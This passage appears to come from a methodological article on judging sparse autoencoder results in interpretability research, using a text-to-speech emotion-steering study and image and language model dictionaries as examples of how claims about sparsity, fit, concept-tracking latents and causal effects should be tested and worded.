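| L0 / $d$ | 2.5% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 6.3%; 0.78% |
| Dead latents | none by a test of one million tokens | share silent on 5,000 tokens | number silent or below a small firing rate | share silent for 10,000 training steps |
| Spread of firing | density histogram | not one of its three standard measures | no firing histogram | entropy, Gini coefficient, share of the busiest tenth |
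| Fit | normalised error, no held-out split stated with it | relative error on held-out tokens | normalised error and cosine similarity on held-out images | explained variance and squared error on held-out text |
| Effect on the model | speech under steering | loss recovered, against zeroing | KL divergence and lost accuracy | loss recovered against the mean, and KL divergence, both defined in an appendix |
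| L0 values | 32 in the main analysis | several | 6.75 to 151 | about 16 to 128 |

Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows why a report should include both fit and behaviour. They put the reconstructions back into the image model and measured how its classifications changed. The ReLU autoencoder with a cosine similarity of 0.91 lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points. Another ReLU autoencoder, with an L0 of 151, had a lower normalised error than TopK at 32 (0.22 against 0.26), but a slightly higher KL divergence (0.24 against 0.21). These last two differences are small, and the paper reports one run of each autoencoder, so the ranking could change with another seed. The paper also doesn't compare the autoencoders with a random dictionary.

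Chaudhry and colleagues give the fullest account of how firing is distributed, but their tables are inconsistent about one measure. For each latent, they find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of any other latent, then take the 90th percentile over latents. An arrow marks higher values as better in the Pythia table but lower values as better in the Llama table, and their own method scores best in both. Researchers should decide which direction counts as better before they compare methods.

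### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The text-to-speech study is a good test case because it draws several kinds of conclusion from one autoencoder. In IndexTTS2, a language model produces a sequence of tokens and a second network turns them into sound. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the language model's activations and looked for latents that control emotion.

**The code is sparse.** The ratios of L0 to $m$ and to $d$ are both low, which rules out a full copy of the activation. But with TopK, both ratios are chosen before training, so the density histogram is better evidence. It has a smooth long tail and no large group of silent latents. Some of this smoothness is by design, because the training loss included an auxiliary loss and a term based on how often latents are used. A count of dense latents would help, because an L0 of 32 allows up to 320 latents with densities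 of 0.1.

A normalised error of 0.129 does not show that the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, since the missing 13% of the variance could matter a great deal to the speech. The steering experiments may not show it either. The paper describes two steering methods, which it treats as approximately equivalent. One changes the code and decodes it into a new activation, and the other adds decoder directions to the original activation. Steered speech had word error rates between 0.3% and 2.8%. If the researchers used the first method, these low rates are indirect evidence that the reconstruction keeps the content. If they used the second, as their description of the steering vectors suggests, the reconstruction never enters the model, so the rates are not evidence about it.

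A direct test would replace the activations with the autoencoder's unmodified reconstructions, then measure next-speech-token loss, word error rate and emotion similarity. The test should use texts and speakers the autoencoder has not seen. Training processed about 490 million tokens from 56,000 generations, or almost 8,800 tokens per generation. A sentence or two of speech needs far fewer, so the autoencoder probably saw the same activations many times. The 56,000 generations also came from only 400 texts, so holding out random tokens would not be enough.

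The claim that **a named latent tracks a concept** needs precision and recall on held-out data, including weak activations. The test data should also contain the concept about as often as normal text does. For example, a concept might be present on one token in 1,000, and a latent might fire on 90% of those tokens and 0.5% of the others. Its precision would be 99% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but 15% on normal text.

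For anger, the text-to-speech researchers chose the six latents that best separated angry from neutral speech with the same text and speaker. Across more than 10,000 pairs, each of the six fired at least once in every angry sample and never in a neutral one. This is too consistent to be luck, so the latents do separate angry from neutral speech in this data. But they might respond to any strong emotion, or to something in the recordings that the researchers used to set the style. The next test should include fear, disgust, surprise and the other emotions, with style recordings not used to choose the latents.

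Zhang and colleagues label one latent "hand". It fires on 160 of 23,929 bird photos. Checking those 160 photos for hands would measure the label's precision, but measuring recall would also require searching for hands in photos where the latent doesn't fire. Their selection method keeps more of the photos where it fires for training than random selection does, and accuracy on test images that strongly activate the latent rises from 28.6% to 51.4%. This result supports the selection method but doesn't confirm that the latent detects hands.

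**The latent has a causal effect.** The text-to-speech study has stronger evidence for this claim. Strengthening one latent raised the average pitch by 23 Hz ($p \approx 10^{-4}$) and made the speech louder, with no significant change in duration. The choice of latents also mattered. Twenty listeners rated how accurately steered speech expressed the intended emotion, and the selected latents scored 3.22 out of 5, compared with 1.82 for six random latents from the same dictionary.

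It is less clear that the autoencoder was necessary. Adding the average difference between emotional and neutral activations scored 3.10 without one. The comparison with random latents should also cover many random sets, to show how much their scores vary. On an automatic measure of similarity to angry speech, the selected latents scored 0.912 and the random ones 0.892. Latents chosen by two other sensible criteria scored only 0.822 and 0.825, which suggests that the score can vary a lot between sets of six latents.

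Steering also doesn't show what a latent does in normal operation. In tests of single latents, the researchers added or subtracted up to 60 from the latent's value. Subtracting 60 makes any value below 60 negative, and the encoder never produces negative values. Setting the selected latents to zero in emotional speech would be a cleaner test of whether the model relies on them. The control should remove other latents that make an equally large contribution to the activation.

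The study does not establish that the dictionary recovers the model's features, and one result counts against a simple version of that claim. The researchers also trained a wider autoencoder, with 10,240 latents. Its reconstruction error was lower, but its emotion latents were more fragmented, so the researchers kept the narrower dictionary. That choice is reasonable for controlling speech, but the result means that the number of latents an emotion seems to involve depends on the dictionary's width as well as on the speech model.

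So far, the study supports the claim that these directions are useful for controlling emotion in IndexTTS2, but not that they are the model's own emotion features. Repeat runs, a sweep over L0 and a frozen baseline could strengthen the case for the second claim, but even good results on all three would leave some doubt, because different runs can learn the same mixtures.

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. A latent can track a concept well even if the dictionary reconstructs poorly, and adding a large enough random direction to a model's activations will usually change its output.

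### Claims about sets of latents

Some claims concern a whole set of active latents, such as the claim that two prompts have the same active latents or that a certain set carries out a computation. Testing each latent separately is not enough to support these claims, because the set's membership can be unstable even when every latent in it has a clear meaning.

In Li's study of TopK autoencoders, switching off one latent usually changed the active set at the next layer, but Li counted a set as changed even if only one latent was replaced. If one of 32 active latents is replaced, the two sets still share 31 of their 33 distinct latents, an overlap of 94%. However, the latents that entered or left made up most of the change in the code, so they matter even when the overlap is high.

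Three checks would make a claim about a set more credible:

- Disturb the activation slightly, and report the average overlap between the old and new sets as well as how often anything changes.
- Report the gap between the weakest selected latent and the strongest rejected one, relative to the cut-off. When the gap is tiny, the boundary of the set is nearly arbitrary.
- After an intervention, let the autoencoder select its active latents again and compare the result with one that keeps the old set. Then measure the actual effect in the model, because Li found that a better prediction of the code can be a worse prediction of the output.

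Sets of latents that researchers choose by ranking need a similar check. The text-to-speech study found no overlap between the sets of six latents selected for each of three emotions, but the paper notes that overlap may appear under other thresholds or selection methods. All six anger latents had the highest possible score. If other latents tied with them, the choice of these six was arbitrary. Repeating the selection on separate halves of the data would show how stable the sets are.

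### Wording results from a weak dictionary

A dense or poorly fitting dictionary can still support a useful finding, as long as the stated claim doesn't depend on the property that is weak.

Poor fit weakens negative claims most. For example, Chaudhry and colleagues' adaptive elastic net on Llama 3.1 8B explained only 20% of the variance. If one of its latents fires on French text with high precision and recall, that result is still valid. But if none does, the concept may be in the unexplained 80%. A report that attributes 60% of an effect to ten latents should also specify whether that is the effect in the original model or in a model running on reconstructions.

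With dense latents, the safest claims are about the line or subspace they span. When L0 is a large share of $d$, a claim about a single latent needs a comparison with neurons and random directions.

| Evidence | Too strong | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of 0.2, no latent found for a concept | "The model does not represent this concept." | "This dictionary, which explains 20% of the variance, has no latent that we could match to the concept." |
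| Two opposite dense latents that follow position in the sentence | "These latents are the model's two position features." | "The activation varies with sentence position along the line that these latents share." |
| L0 close to $d$, nearly perfect reconstruction | "The activation decomposes into these concepts." | "The code keeps nearly all the information in the activation, but may be a copy of it in other coordinates." |
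| Good fit, high excess loss | "The dictionary captures what the layer computes." | "The dictionary captures most of the variance but misses information that the model uses." |
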